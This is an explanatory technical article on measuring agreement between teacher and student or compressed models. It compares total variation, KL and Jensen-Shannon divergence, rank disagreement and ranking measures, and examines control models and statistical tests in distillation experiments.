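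The fraction of top tokens that changed was usually close to the average total variation. The ratio of the first to the second had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 would usually mean that about 4% of the top tokens had changed.

The ratio need not be near 1 at a single position. It is 1 / 0.05, or 20, for student A and 0 for student B. But one position like A's and two like B's have a combined total variation of 0.99 and one changed answer, so their combined ratio is about 1. The proof above does not imply a ratio near 1, because it allows many more changes than Felicio observed. The typical copy reached only 16% of the limit that follows from the proof.

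Felicio's explanation is easiest to follow when only two tokens compete. Let g be the difference between their logits, and suppose compression shifts g by a small amount Δ, up as often as down. Suppose also that small values of g are evenly spread, with a share ρ of all positions per unit of g.

- The top token changes where g is smaller than Δ and the shift goes against the leading token. This happens at a share ρΔ / 2 of the positions.
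- At each position, total variation is the change in the leading token's probability, which is Δ times the slope of that probability as g increases. The probability climbs from ½ when g is 0 towards 1 when g is large, so over all values of g the slopes add up to ½. The average total variation is then also ρΔ / 2.

Real models differ from this in two ways. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel out.

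The ratio also held up in tests whose criteria Felicio fixed in advance. On a new set of programming problems, it was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. For three models outside the main study, 37 of 38 copies made with working compression software or released by the developer stayed within the earlier range. The exceptions were mostly on code, where the median for one of the three, Mistral-Nemo, fell to 0.91.

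The number of changed tokens still does not show how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on school mathematics problems and changed nearly the same number of tokens. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Why KL is hard to compare across texts

For small changes, the number of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. If compression shifts every logit by an amount proportional to ε, the gap between the top two logits also shifts in proportion to ε, and the number of changed tokens grows at the same rate. KL divergence grows only as ε², because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Across Felicio's pairs of model and text, the fitted exponent was between 0.46 and 0.58, close to the ½ of a square root.

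An improvement in KL divergence looks larger than the improvement in answers. Quantisation-aware training prepares a model for low-precision weights while it is still learning. It cut KL divergence to between 29% and 57% of the level seen when an ordinary model is quantised after training, but it cut the number of changed tokens only to between 55% and 77%.

Two texts with the same average KL divergence can also differ in how many tokens change. Suppose each text has 100 tokens. In the first, the KL divergence is 0.01 at every token. In the second, it is 1 at a single token and 0 at the other 99. Both texts average 0.01. However, the number of changed tokens depends on the square root of the KL divergence at each token, which averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second. By this estimate, the first text would have ten times as many changed tokens as the second.

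Real texts also differ in this way, though less drastically. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models are nearly certain of most tokens, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. The average of the square roots of the per-token divergences was only 38% of the square root of their average, compared with 75% on ordinary encyclopedia text. This is the main reason the number of changed tokens per unit of √KL varied about fourfold, from 0.130 to 0.565, across Felicio's 54 pairs of model and text.

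A reader who compares KL figures from two reports can therefore rank the copies in the wrong order. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were scored on the same text, the copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens in only 0.2% of pairs. When both the model and the text differed, KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%.

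Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same weakness because it also grows with the square of a small change. The number of changed tokens divided by the square root of the divergence varied 3.6-fold across models and texts, while the number divided by total variation varied only 1.33-fold.

A student can have the same average activation distance from its teacher on two data sets but very different average Jensen-Shannon divergences. If the student matches the teacher exactly on nine of ten inputs, and on the tenth each is completely certain of a different class, the average activation distance is 0.141 and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.069. If instead the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on all ten inputs, and the student gives them 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the average activation distance is still 0.141, but the average Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0053,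 about one-thirteenth as large. The student's top class differs from the teacher's on all ten inputs in the second case, compared with one in the first.

Something similar may explain two of Mason-Williams and colleagues' results for self-distilled students at a teacher weight of 0.9. The ResNet-50 students on TinyImageNet had an activation distance of 0.155 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.039. On SpeechCommands, a set of recorded words in 35 classes, students built on the audio network VGGish had a slightly lower activation distance of 0.147 but a much higher divergence of 0.059. They also disagreed with their teacher less often, on 11.4% of inputs compared with 15.1% for the ResNet-50 students. These results would be consistent with larger differences on fewer inputs in SpeechCommands, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

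### Whether the ratio carries over to students

Felicio's 802 models were all compressed copies of the original, and compression changed them in a way that resembles random noise. A distilled student usually starts from its own initial weights, so its logits may differ systematically from the teacher's. Felicio lists distillation as untested, and the ratio of about 1 may not apply to distilled students.

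The closest evidence in its favour comes from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. Felicio tested 20 draft models, which were smaller models from the same family as the large one, not copies of it. Total variation predicted how often the top tokens differed, with an average error of 3.6%. This is encouraging, but all 20 pairs were tested on the same set of mathematics problems.

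Newly trained networks also provide a clear counterexample. On SVHN, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with equal probabilities for every class in place of the teacher's outputs. At a weight of 0.9 on these uniform targets, the networks had an average activation distance of 0.849 from the teacher but disagreed with it on only 4.6% of the images. Total variation is at least activation distance divided by √2, so it averaged at least 0.60, and the ratio of changed answers to total variation was at most 0.08. These networks were far less confident than the teacher, and a difference in overall confidence can produce large distances without changing any answers. For the self-distilled students on the same data, the same calculation limits the ratio to at most about 1.0, which is compatible with Felicio's ratio but doesn't establish it.

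### Infinite values and other numerical failures

Mason-Williams and colleagues report some Jensen-Shannon divergence results as "inf, nan" (infinity and not a number) for VGGish networks on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city sounds in ten classes. These entries must be numerical errors, because the divergence can't exceed 0.693 on any input and therefore neither can its average.

The most likely cause is that some probabilities were rounded to zero. In exact arithmetic the softmax never outputs zero, but 32-bit floating-point numbers can't hold positive values much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so a class whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest one gets a probability of exactly 0. If both models give a class a probability of 0, the formula contains 0 / 0, which evaluates to "not a number" unless the code counts that term as zero. If one probability is 0 and the other is the smallest positive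 number that can be stored, their average may also round to 0, and dividing by it gives infinity. Each entry is normally a mean over ten runs with its standard error. One infinite run makes the mean infinite and the standard error "not a number", because calculating the standard error then requires subtracting infinity from infinity.

The pattern of failures fits this explanation. For the first of three teachers, the error affected the networks trained on labels alone and the students with a teacher weight of 0.1. For the second, it affected the label-only networks and the students at all three weights. The error never occurred with the third teacher, which had a training accuracy of 94.7%, compared with about 99.5% for the other two. This teacher was probably less confident, which matters because the average of the two models' probabilities rounds to zero only if both give a class almost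 no probability. The networks trained on uniform targets never produced the error either. Even at a weight of 0.1, their training pushes them to give every wrong class a probability of about 1%.

Activation distance uses no logarithms or division, and it stayed finite for the same networks. Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be used for the comparison when the control's value is infinite, because any student with a finite value would look closer to the teacher. Counting terms with zero probability as zero and calculating with higher precision can avoid the problem.

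Rounding can affect top answers as well. Many language models store their logits in a 16-bit format, where neighbouring values are 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. In Felicio's reference texts, the top two tokens were tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and a tiny disturbance there can change the answer. Under the mildest forms of compression, ties accounted for most of the changed tokens. Felicio therefore recalculated the final layer with 32-bit numbers for every analysis that depended on the gap between the top two tokens.

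## Rank disagreement across all the classes

Rank disagreement, the last of the four measures, compares the order in which two models rank the classes, regardless of how large the probabilities are. In a classifier with many classes, most of that ranking covers classes that both models give almost no probability.

### Why the order of unlikely classes might matter

The example of the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot suggests that a model's ranking of wrong answers reflects similarities between classes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, found such patterns in networks trained on CIFAR-100. For photographs of maples, for example, the average ranking of the other trees was oak, willow, pine, palm. They wrote down five such rankings and measured how closely different networks' rankings matched them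 on individual images. A small network and a much larger one matched them about equally well, although the larger one's probabilities for the wrong classes varied only a third as much. Any measure of distance between probabilities would show a difference between the two networks, even though they ranked the classes in much the same way.

Furlanello and colleagues tested whether this information helps a student. They trained some students on the teacher's outputs alone, and others on the same outputs with the probabilities randomly shuffled among all classes except the top one. Shuffling keeps the teacher's confidence in its top class but destroys the link between each remaining class and its probability. On CIFAR-100, averaged across four network sizes, students trained on the original outputs had error rates 1.0 percentage point below their teachers', and students trained on the shuffled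 outputs had error rates 0.4 points below. The differences are small, but the order was the same at all four sizes.

The bottom of the ranking may still be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues note that ordinary training hardly constrains a network's very negative logits. Higher temperatures give those logits more weight in distillation, but when they shrank their student for handwritten digits to 30 units per layer, temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked better than higher ones. They took this as a strong sign that ignoring the very negative logits can help a very small student.

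### Counting positions

If each model ranks K classes by probability, the value for one input is

rank disagreement = (number of positions with different classes) / K

and the reported figure is the average over all test inputs.

In the earlier example with three classes, the teacher's order is 1, 2, 3. Student A's order is 2, 1, 3, which differs at two of the three positions, so its rank disagreement is 0.67. Student B has the teacher's order and scores 0, despite being far more confident. *RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for distilling ranking models, points out that scores determine an order but can't be recovered from it. Rank disagreement can therefore supplement the distances but not replace them.

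The formula that Mason-Williams and colleagues print omits the division by K, which would allow values up to 10 for a classifier with ten classes. All their reported values are below 1, so they must be shares of the classes.

### One class out of place

Suppose the teacher ranks five classes ABCDE and the student ranks them BCDEA. The student has moved one class from the top to the bottom and kept the other four in order. But every class is now in a different position, so rank disagreement is 1, its maximum. A student that reverses the order to EDCBA scores only 0.8, because C stays in the middle.

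Kendall's tau avoids this problem by comparing pairs of classes. Five classes form ten pairs. In BCDEA, the six pairs without A keep their order and the four with A reverse it, so

tau = (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Rank disagreement also doesn't measure how far apart a class's two ranks are. A class ranked 500th in one list and 501st in the other counts as much as one ranked 2nd and 900th.

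### The chance level

Two random orderings of K classes match at one position on average, for any K, because each of the K positions matches with probability 1/K. The chance level of rank disagreement is therefore 1 − 1/K, which approaches 1 as K grows.

The table compares this level with Mason-Williams and colleagues' results for students at a teacher weight of 0.9. The ImageNet student is a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 teacher, and the other students have the same architecture as their teachers. The last column converts each result into the average number of matching positions.

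| | Classes | Chance level | Rank disagreement | Matching positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 0.900 | 0.681 | 3.2 |
| UrbanSound8K | 10 | 0.900 | 0.678 | 3.2 |
| SpeechCommands | 35 | 0.971 | 0.878 | 4.3 |
| TinyShakespeare | 65 | 0.985 | 0.891 | 7.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.995 | 0.939 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | about 3 |

The TinyImageNet student has a much higher rank disagreement than the SVHN student, even though the TinyImageNet student matches its teacher at almost four times as many positions in the ranking. Raw rank disagreement values are therefore not comparable between data sets with different numbers of classes.

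Random orders are also too easy a baseline, because accurate models usually agree on the top class. If two models always agree on it and rank the other classes at random, they match at two positions on average, the top one and one other, so with ten classes their average rank disagreement is 0.80. The results for ten classes range from about 0.68 to 0.80. The values near 0.80 come from networks trained on uniform targets, which don't rank any wrong class above another.

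On ImageNet, rank disagreement was 0.997 with or without a teacher, except for students trained at a temperature of 2, where it was 0.996. One matching position changes the measure by 0.001, the last digit reported. Statistical tests found that students were closer to the teacher than the controls were at the two higher teacher weights, so the unrounded values must differ, but the published values don't show by how much.

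A rank disagreement near the maximum does not show that the order is random, though Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the order is "more stochastic" when there are many classes. If a student swapped the teacher's 1st and 2nd classes, its 3rd and 4th, and so on through all 1,000, every position would differ and rank disagreement would be 1. Yet only 500 of the 499,500 pairs would have changed order, and tau would be 0.998. With so many classes, neighbouring logits are often close together, so small errors can change exact positions.

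### Measures that allow for near misses

Several other measures compare rankings less strictly:

- Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two models' ranks for each class. Its penalty grows with the square of the distance a class has moved.
- Top-k overlap is the share of one model's k most probable classes that are also among the other's. It ignores their order and everything below them.
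- Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues proposed in 2010, is a weighted average of the top-k overlaps for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives the weight at depth k as (1 − p) · pᵏ⁻¹, where p is between 0 and 1. A small p puts most of the weight on the top of the list. Average overlap, which *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) describes alongside rank-biased overlap, weights all depths equally.

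The next table compares four possible student rankings with a teacher's ranking of ABCDE. Rank-biased overlap uses p = 0.5 and is rescaled so that identical lists of five score 1. Rank disagreement is lower when the rankings are more similar, while the other measures are higher.

| | BACDE | ABCED | BCDEA | EDCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank disagreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
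| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average overlap | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The first two students each swap one pair of neighbouring classes, but only the first changes the top answer. Only the last two measures give them different scores. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) prefers rank-biased overlap to Kendall's tau because tau counts such a swap equally wherever it occurs, and because in long lists the many agreements and disagreements near the bottom can dominate tau.

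A high rank correlation doesn't by itself show that a student learned from its teacher, because networks trained separately can also have one. Li and colleagues compared ResNeXt networks of different sizes, trained separately on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the Spearman correlations were above 0.85, and two networks ranked a given pair of classes in the same order about 87.5% of the time (a tau of 0.75). Sharing the top class guarantees agreement on only 9 of the 45 pairs, so most of this similarity must come from how the networks rank the wrong classes. These figures are for training images and might be lower on new ones.

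Distillation does not always preserve the teacher's ranking of the classes. *Efficient and Robust Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (2024) reports that training with KL divergence can change the order of the wrong classes, and that the rank correlation between student and teacher was lower for larger teachers.

### Closer in order, further in probability

A student can move towards its teacher's ranking while moving away from the teacher's probabilities. In *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation*, Han, Wu and Huang (2026) trained student language models on their own responses, with the teacher evaluating each position. Some students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its top eight tokens, while others learned only the order of those tokens, from a loss that penalises the student whenever it doesn't clearly prefer each token to the next one on the teacher's list.

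Han and colleagues tracked both kinds of student, each with 1.7 billion parameters, during training with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student trained on order had the higher Jensen-Shannon divergence from the teacher, and the gap grew during training. But it ended with a clearly higher Kendall's tau and almost always had the larger top-8 overlap. The two students agreed with the teacher's top answer about equally often. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the student trained on order averaged 40.7% and the other averaged 38.1%. Training on order also gave the higher average in the five other teacher-student pairings, by 0.3 to 2.9 points.

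As expected, each student did best on the measure closest to its own training loss. Each was also compared with the teacher on its own responses, so the texts differed between students. Still, anyone who looked only at the divergence would have picked the student that was weaker at math as the better copy of the teacher.

### Raising the temperature

Mason-Williams and colleagues found a different split when they distilled Nano-GPT into the half-width Pico-GPT on TinyShakespeare. They trained students at temperatures of 1, 2 and 4. These are the results at a teacher weight of 0.9, with Pico-GPTs trained on the text alone in the last column:

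| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank disagreement | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.915 |
| Matching positions (of 65) | 5.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Prediction disagreement | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Activation distance | 0.172 | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.571 |

As the temperature rose, the students' ranking of the 65 characters came closer to the teacher's, but their top answers matched the teacher's less often and their accuracy fell. The same happened with the other two teachers.

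This is probably because a high temperature gives every logit nearly equal weight, as Stanton and colleagues note. At T = 1, the KL term's gradient for each logit is proportional to the difference between the two models' probabilities for that class, so errors in unlikely classes have almost no effect. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, try to correct this by adding a second loss based on tau.

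Suppose a teacher gives four classes the logits 6, 4, −4 and −6. One student swaps the first two logits and another swaps the last two, so their logit errors are the same size. At temperature T = 1, the distillation gradient that corrects the first student's error is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as large as the one that corrects the second's. At T = 4, it is e²·⁵ (about 12) times as large. The ratio approaches 1 as T increases.

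At most positions in a text, only a few of the 65 characters are plausible. A higher temperature therefore puts more of the training into characters that will almost never come next, so a student half as wide as its teacher may match the plausible ones less closely. Stanton and colleagues give 4 as an example of a moderate temperature that lets a small student concentrate on the teacher's top predictions. For Pico-GPT, even a temperature of 2 gave worse results than 1 on both accuracy and top answers.

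Omitting the T² factor may also have contributed. Without it, the teacher's influence weakens as T rises, which should make the students more like those trained without a teacher. This can't explain everything, because at T = 4 the students were less accurate than those trained without a teacher, and their rank disagreement had moved away from that of those students.

Mason-Williams and colleagues summarise the result as "less transfer at higher temperature values". That fits the other three measures, but the students at T = 4 were the closest to the teacher by rank disagreement. They argue that a very high temperature cancels the effect of distillation by making the teacher's outputs uniform. But the same temperature also flattens the student's outputs during training, so the student still has to reproduce the differences between the teacher's logits to match the teacher's outputs. Pico-GPTs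 trained on uniform targets had a rank disagreement of 0.950 at T = 1 and 0.951 at T = 4, so the distilled students' improvement depended on the teacher's outputs, not on the temperature alone.

The students at T = 4 thus matched the teacher's ranking in more positions but matched its top answers less often. Rank disagreement counts all 65 positions equally, so it can't show whether the two or so extra matches were among plausible characters or among those that hardly ever occur. Top-k overlap or rank-biased overlap could help determine which, but Mason-Williams and colleagues report neither.

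## What agreement would be without the teacher

In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, distillation added less agreement with the teacher on SVHN than on Shakespeare text, even though the SVHN students agreed with their teacher more often. Self-distilled ResNet-18s gave the same top answer as their teacher on 95.8% of the SVHN test images, but ResNet-18s trained on the labels alone already did so on 95.5%, so distillation added 0.3 percentage points. Self-distilled Nano-GPTs matched their teacher on 81.8% of the characters in the Shakespeare test text, compared with 75.4% for Nano-GPTs trained on the text alone, a gain of 6.4 points.

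A student's distance from its teacher means little until we know how far away it would have been anyway. That requires a control, a model that resembles the student as closely as possible but never learned from the teacher. Researchers have used three kinds, and they differ in what they keep the same:

| Control | Learns from | Same as for the student | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of another teacher | Another teacher's outputs | The whole distillation procedure | Which teacher it imitates |
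| Independent control | Labels alone | Architecture, data, initial weights | No second target |
| Uniform-target control | Labels and equal probabilities | As above, plus the form of the loss | No information in the second target |

### A student of a different teacher

Stanton and colleagues train a second student in exactly the same way as the first, but from a separately trained teacher. They then measure how well each student agrees with the first teacher. Suppose the first student agrees with it on 80% of inputs and the second on 79%. The second student has never seen the first teacher's outputs, so nearly all of the first student's agreement must come from what any well-trained student would get right or wrong.

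Their results on CIFAR-100 were often close to this invented case. They distilled ensembles of up to five ResNet-56s and tried various ways of altering the training images to improve the match. The best method reached 86% agreement with a five-network ensemble. Students of an independent teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

This is a strict control. If both teachers have learned that maples look like oaks, each student can learn it from its own teacher, and the comparison cancels it out. Only what is peculiar to one teacher remains. This is the right measure for a company that has tested a particular teacher and wants its student to behave the same way, but it understates how much a student learns from having a teacher. Ensembles probably make the control even stricter, because averaging removes some of the differences between individual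 networks and so makes two ensembles more alike.

### Training on the labels alone

The independent control trains on the true labels, with no teacher term in its loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues call theirs SIDDO, for "same initialisation, different data order". It starts from the teacher's initial weights but trains on the examples in a different order. They give each student and its control the same initial weights and data order, so that only the loss differs.

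A control that starts from the teacher's initial weights may agree with the teacher more, making it harder for the student to beat. Starting from the same weights reduced churn between Bhojanapalli and colleagues' label-trained networks. But Stanton and colleagues found no such effect when they distilled ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100. Ten students started from random weights and ten from the teacher's initial weights, and their average agreement with the teacher was 77.2% and 77.1%, respectively. Their students normally trained with a smaller learning rate and smaller batches than their teachers, which may have erased the influence of the starting point. Either way, the comparison is fair as long as the student and control start from the same weights.

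When the student is smaller than the teacher, the control can't share the teacher's initialisation, because a ResNet-50's weights don't fit into a ResNet-18. The control is then a small network trained without a teacher.

The independent control is imperfect because it differs from the student in two ways. It gets no information from the teacher, and it never trains on softened targets, which can change a network's accuracy and confidence even if they contain no information.

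### Training on equal probabilities

The uniform-target control separates these two effects. It keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K:

loss = (1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · KL(u ‖ s)

Mason-Williams and colleagues call this random control distillation (RCD), although nothing about the target is random. It amounts to label smoothing, a standard technique that takes some probability away from the correct class in the training target and spreads it evenly over all the classes. The derivation is short:

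1. KL(u ‖ s) equals the cross-entropy H(u, s) minus ln K.
2. Cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the student's log probabilities, with the target's probabilities as weights. Two cross-entropies with the same student can therefore be merged by mixing their targets: (1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · H(u, s) = H((1 − α)y + αu, s).
3. The loss is then H((1 − α)y + αu, s) − α ln K. The last term doesn't depend on the student, so training ignores it, and the rest is the loss for label smoothing.

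With 200 classes and α = 0.1, the target gives 90.05% to the correct class and 0.05% to every other class. Mason-Williams and colleagues checked the equivalence by training networks on TinyImageNet with the uniform-target control and with label smoothing. At α = 0.1, prediction disagreement with the teacher was 0.190 for the control and 0.189 for label smoothing, and at the two higher values of α the figures for both methods were identical to three decimals. The equivalence is exact only at T = 1, because a higher temperature flattens the student's probabilities in the KL term but not in the label term.

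Using the same α for the student and the control doesn't soften their targets equally. The TinyImageNet teacher had a training loss of 0.0014, so it typically gave the correct class a probability of about 99.9% on its training images. At α = 0.9, the combined target for the correct class is also about 99.9% for the student but 10.45% for the uniform-target control, which leaves that control far less confident. A control trained on Furlanello and colleagues' shuffled outputs, which keep the teacher's confidence, would be a closer match, as would a student of another teacher.

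Even so, the uniform-target control can help identify results that would look like copying if compared only with the independent control. On ImageNet, distillation at α = 0.9 cut the ResNet-18s' Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.260 to 0.106, but uniform targets at α = 0.5, which contain no information from the teacher, cut it to 0.099.

### Four thousand models

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models. In each self-distillation setting (one architecture on one data set), they trained three teachers from different random seeds. For each teacher, they trained ten independent controls, plus ten students and ten uniform-target controls at each of three teacher weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). Each setting therefore had 213 models, including the teachers, and twelve such settings account for 2,556 of the total. The rest were used in experiments with smaller students, higher temperatures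 and other variations.

Training ten of each is useful because separately distilled students can vary a lot. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* reports substantial differences between students distilled in the standard way, in model classes ranging from linear regression to large language models. Controls vary too. On UrbanSound8K, the independent controls for the second VGGish teacher had a mean disagreement of 0.272 (standard error 0.035), compared with 0.199 (standard error 0.001) for the students at α = 0.9. A few of the ten controls probably trained badly, since the group's average accuracy was also low and unusually variable. If one of those had been the only control, the teacher would have been credited with a very large effect.

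To decide whether students were closer to the teacher than the controls, Mason-Williams and colleagues used the one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For one measure, one teacher and one value of α, it works as follows:

1. Subtract each student's distance from the teacher from that of the control it is paired with. A positive difference means that the student is closer.
2. Rank the ten differences from 1 to 10 by size, ignoring their signs.
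3. Add up the ranks of the negative differences.
4. If distillation had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of patterns whose sum is as small as the observed one or smaller.

If the student is closer in all ten pairs, the sum is 0 and only one pattern qualifies, so p is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If the control is closer only in the pair with the largest difference, the sum is 10 and p is 0.042.

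Testing four measures makes a false positive more likely than testing one. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With four tests at the 5% level, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.0125, the next with 0.025, then 0.0375 and 0.05. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones.

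They call transfer "statistically supported" when the corrected tests are significant and most of the four measures favour the student over both the independent and the uniform-target control. If the raw values are still close to the controls', they call the transfer "marginal", but they set no numerical limit for "close". In practice, a student apparently had to beat the uniform-target control at all three weights. The ImageNet divergence of 0.106 counted as not significant, although the uniform-target control's divergence at the same weight was much higher, at 0.173.

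### How much the teacher changed the answers

The table gives prediction disagreement for the first of the three teachers in each setting except ImageNet, which had only one teacher, a pretrained network. For the uniform-target control, it gives the lowest disagreement across the three weights.

| | Labels alone | Uniform targets | Distilled, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
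| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.153 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| The same, augmented | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.136 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| SpeechCommands, VGGish | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| TinyShakespeare, Nano-GPT | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.182 |

The teacher made the most difference to Nano-GPT and the augmented ResNet-50, where distillation reduced disagreement by 26% and 31% relative to the independent control. Uniform targets reduced it by almost nothing in both cases, so these reductions must have come from the teacher's probabilities. But uniform targets reduced disagreement as much as the teacher did on SVHN, and slightly more when ResNet-50 was distilled into ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet.

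SpeechCommands falls in between. Distillation lowered disagreement by 0.030, and uniform targets lowered it by 0.019. Part of the latter reduction came from higher accuracy. Min-max normalisation, which adjusts for the error rates, gives 0.56 for the independent control, 0.52 for the uniform-target control and 0.47 for the students. By this measure, somewhat under half of the improvement required no teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the reduction on this data set as roughly twofold on all four measures, but their table shows reductions of only 3% for rank disagreement, 21% for prediction disagreement, 23% for activation distance and 31% for Jensen-Shannon divergence.

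The two ResNet-50 rows on TinyImageNet show best why a control is needed. In the second, both teacher and students trained with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images. The students' disagreement with their teacher was modestly lower with augmentation, falling from 0.151 to 0.136. But the independent controls disagreed with their teacher more when augmented, so the reduction due to distillation rose from 0.002 to 0.060, which the students' results alone would not show.

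A likely reason is that the ordinary teacher's outputs added almost nothing to the labels, because it got 99.98% of its training images right with near-total confidence. The augmented teacher got only 84% of its training images right and had a training loss of 0.673, so its outputs differed a good deal from the labels, even though it scored better on the test images (63.9% against 60.5%). The SVHN teachers fit this explanation on a smaller scale. Distillation removed about 5%, 7% and 15% of the control's disagreement, in order of increasing teacher training loss.

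### Accuracy without a teacher

The next table gives accuracy for the same networks, with the best of the three weights for the uniform-target control.

| | Labels alone | Uniform targets | Distilled, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
| The same, augmented | 0.640 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
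| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.703 |
| SpeechCommands, VGGish | 0.870 | 0.892 | 0.884 |
| TinyShakespeare, Nano-GPT | 0.574 | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Uniform targets gave the highest accuracy in five of the seven rows. Picking their best weight favours them slightly, but they still lead in the same five rows if the students also get their best weight. Across all twelve self-distillation settings, again with the first teacher, uniform targets did best in nine. The exceptions were Nano-GPT and another image network, VGG19, on TinyImageNet with and without augmentation. The weight has to be chosen with care, though, because at α = 0.9 the accuracy of the augmented ResNet-50s trained on uniform targets fell to 40.0%.

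A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a student learned from its teacher. On SpeechCommands, distillation raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but label smoothing, which uses no teacher, raised it by 2.2. Conversely, the augmented ResNet-50 students agreed far more with the teacher but were hardly any more accurate.

It doesn't follow that distillation is only label smoothing. Lanzillotta et al. (2024), in *Testing Knowledge Distillation Theories with Dataset Size*, compared distillation with ordinary training on data sets of different sizes. Distillation's advantage in test error consistently grew as the data set shrank, and they conclude that this disproves the label-smoothing explanation. Label smoothing also can't easily explain how Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s without having trained on any, because it gives a 3 the same probability as every other wrong answer.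 In many of Mason-Williams and colleagues' settings, label smoothing seems able to replace the teacher's contribution to accuracy, but it might not do so with less data. It also didn't reproduce the teacher's answers in the settings where distillation changed the student's answers most.

### Significant and tiny

For the ordinary ResNet-50s on TinyImageNet, transfer at α = 0.9 counts as statistically supported. Activation distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence and rank disagreement were significantly lower than the controls' for all three teachers, and prediction disagreement was significantly lower for two of them. But for the first teacher, prediction disagreement dropped only from 0.153 to 0.151, a difference of two images in a thousand. Mean rank disagreement was the same to three decimals, 0.939, for students and independent controls.

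The test produces such results because it depends on the signs of the differences and the order of their sizes, not on the sizes themselves. Ten differences of 0.0001 in the student's favour give a p-value of about 0.001, and so do ten differences of 0.1. This is the lowest p-value possible with ten pairs, so it can't be used to distinguish Nano-GPT's large effect from a negligible one. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect, because it removes some of the variation shared by student and control.

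The raw difference and its standard error are more informative. If the runs are treated as unpaired, which is probably cautious, prediction disagreement fell by 0.002 (standard error about 0.0014) for the ordinary ResNet-50s and by 0.060 (about the same standard error) for the augmented ones.

### Three teachers

Each test compares ten students of one teacher with ten controls. A significant result is evidence that further students of that teacher would also be closer to it than controls. It is only weak evidence about other teachers, and each setting had only three. Even if students were closer than controls for all three teachers, the probability of that by chance would be 1/8, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

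The large effects hardly varied between teachers. For Nano-GPT, disagreement fell from 0.246 to 0.182, from 0.249 to 0.183 and from 0.245 to 0.180 with the three teachers. The small effects were less consistent. For the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a network for classifying sounds, disagreement on UrbanSound8K went from 0.074 to 0.073 with the first teacher, 0.078 to 0.073 with the second and 0.071 to 0.072 with the third. Only the second result was significant, so a study using that teacher alone would have reported transfer that the other two did not show.

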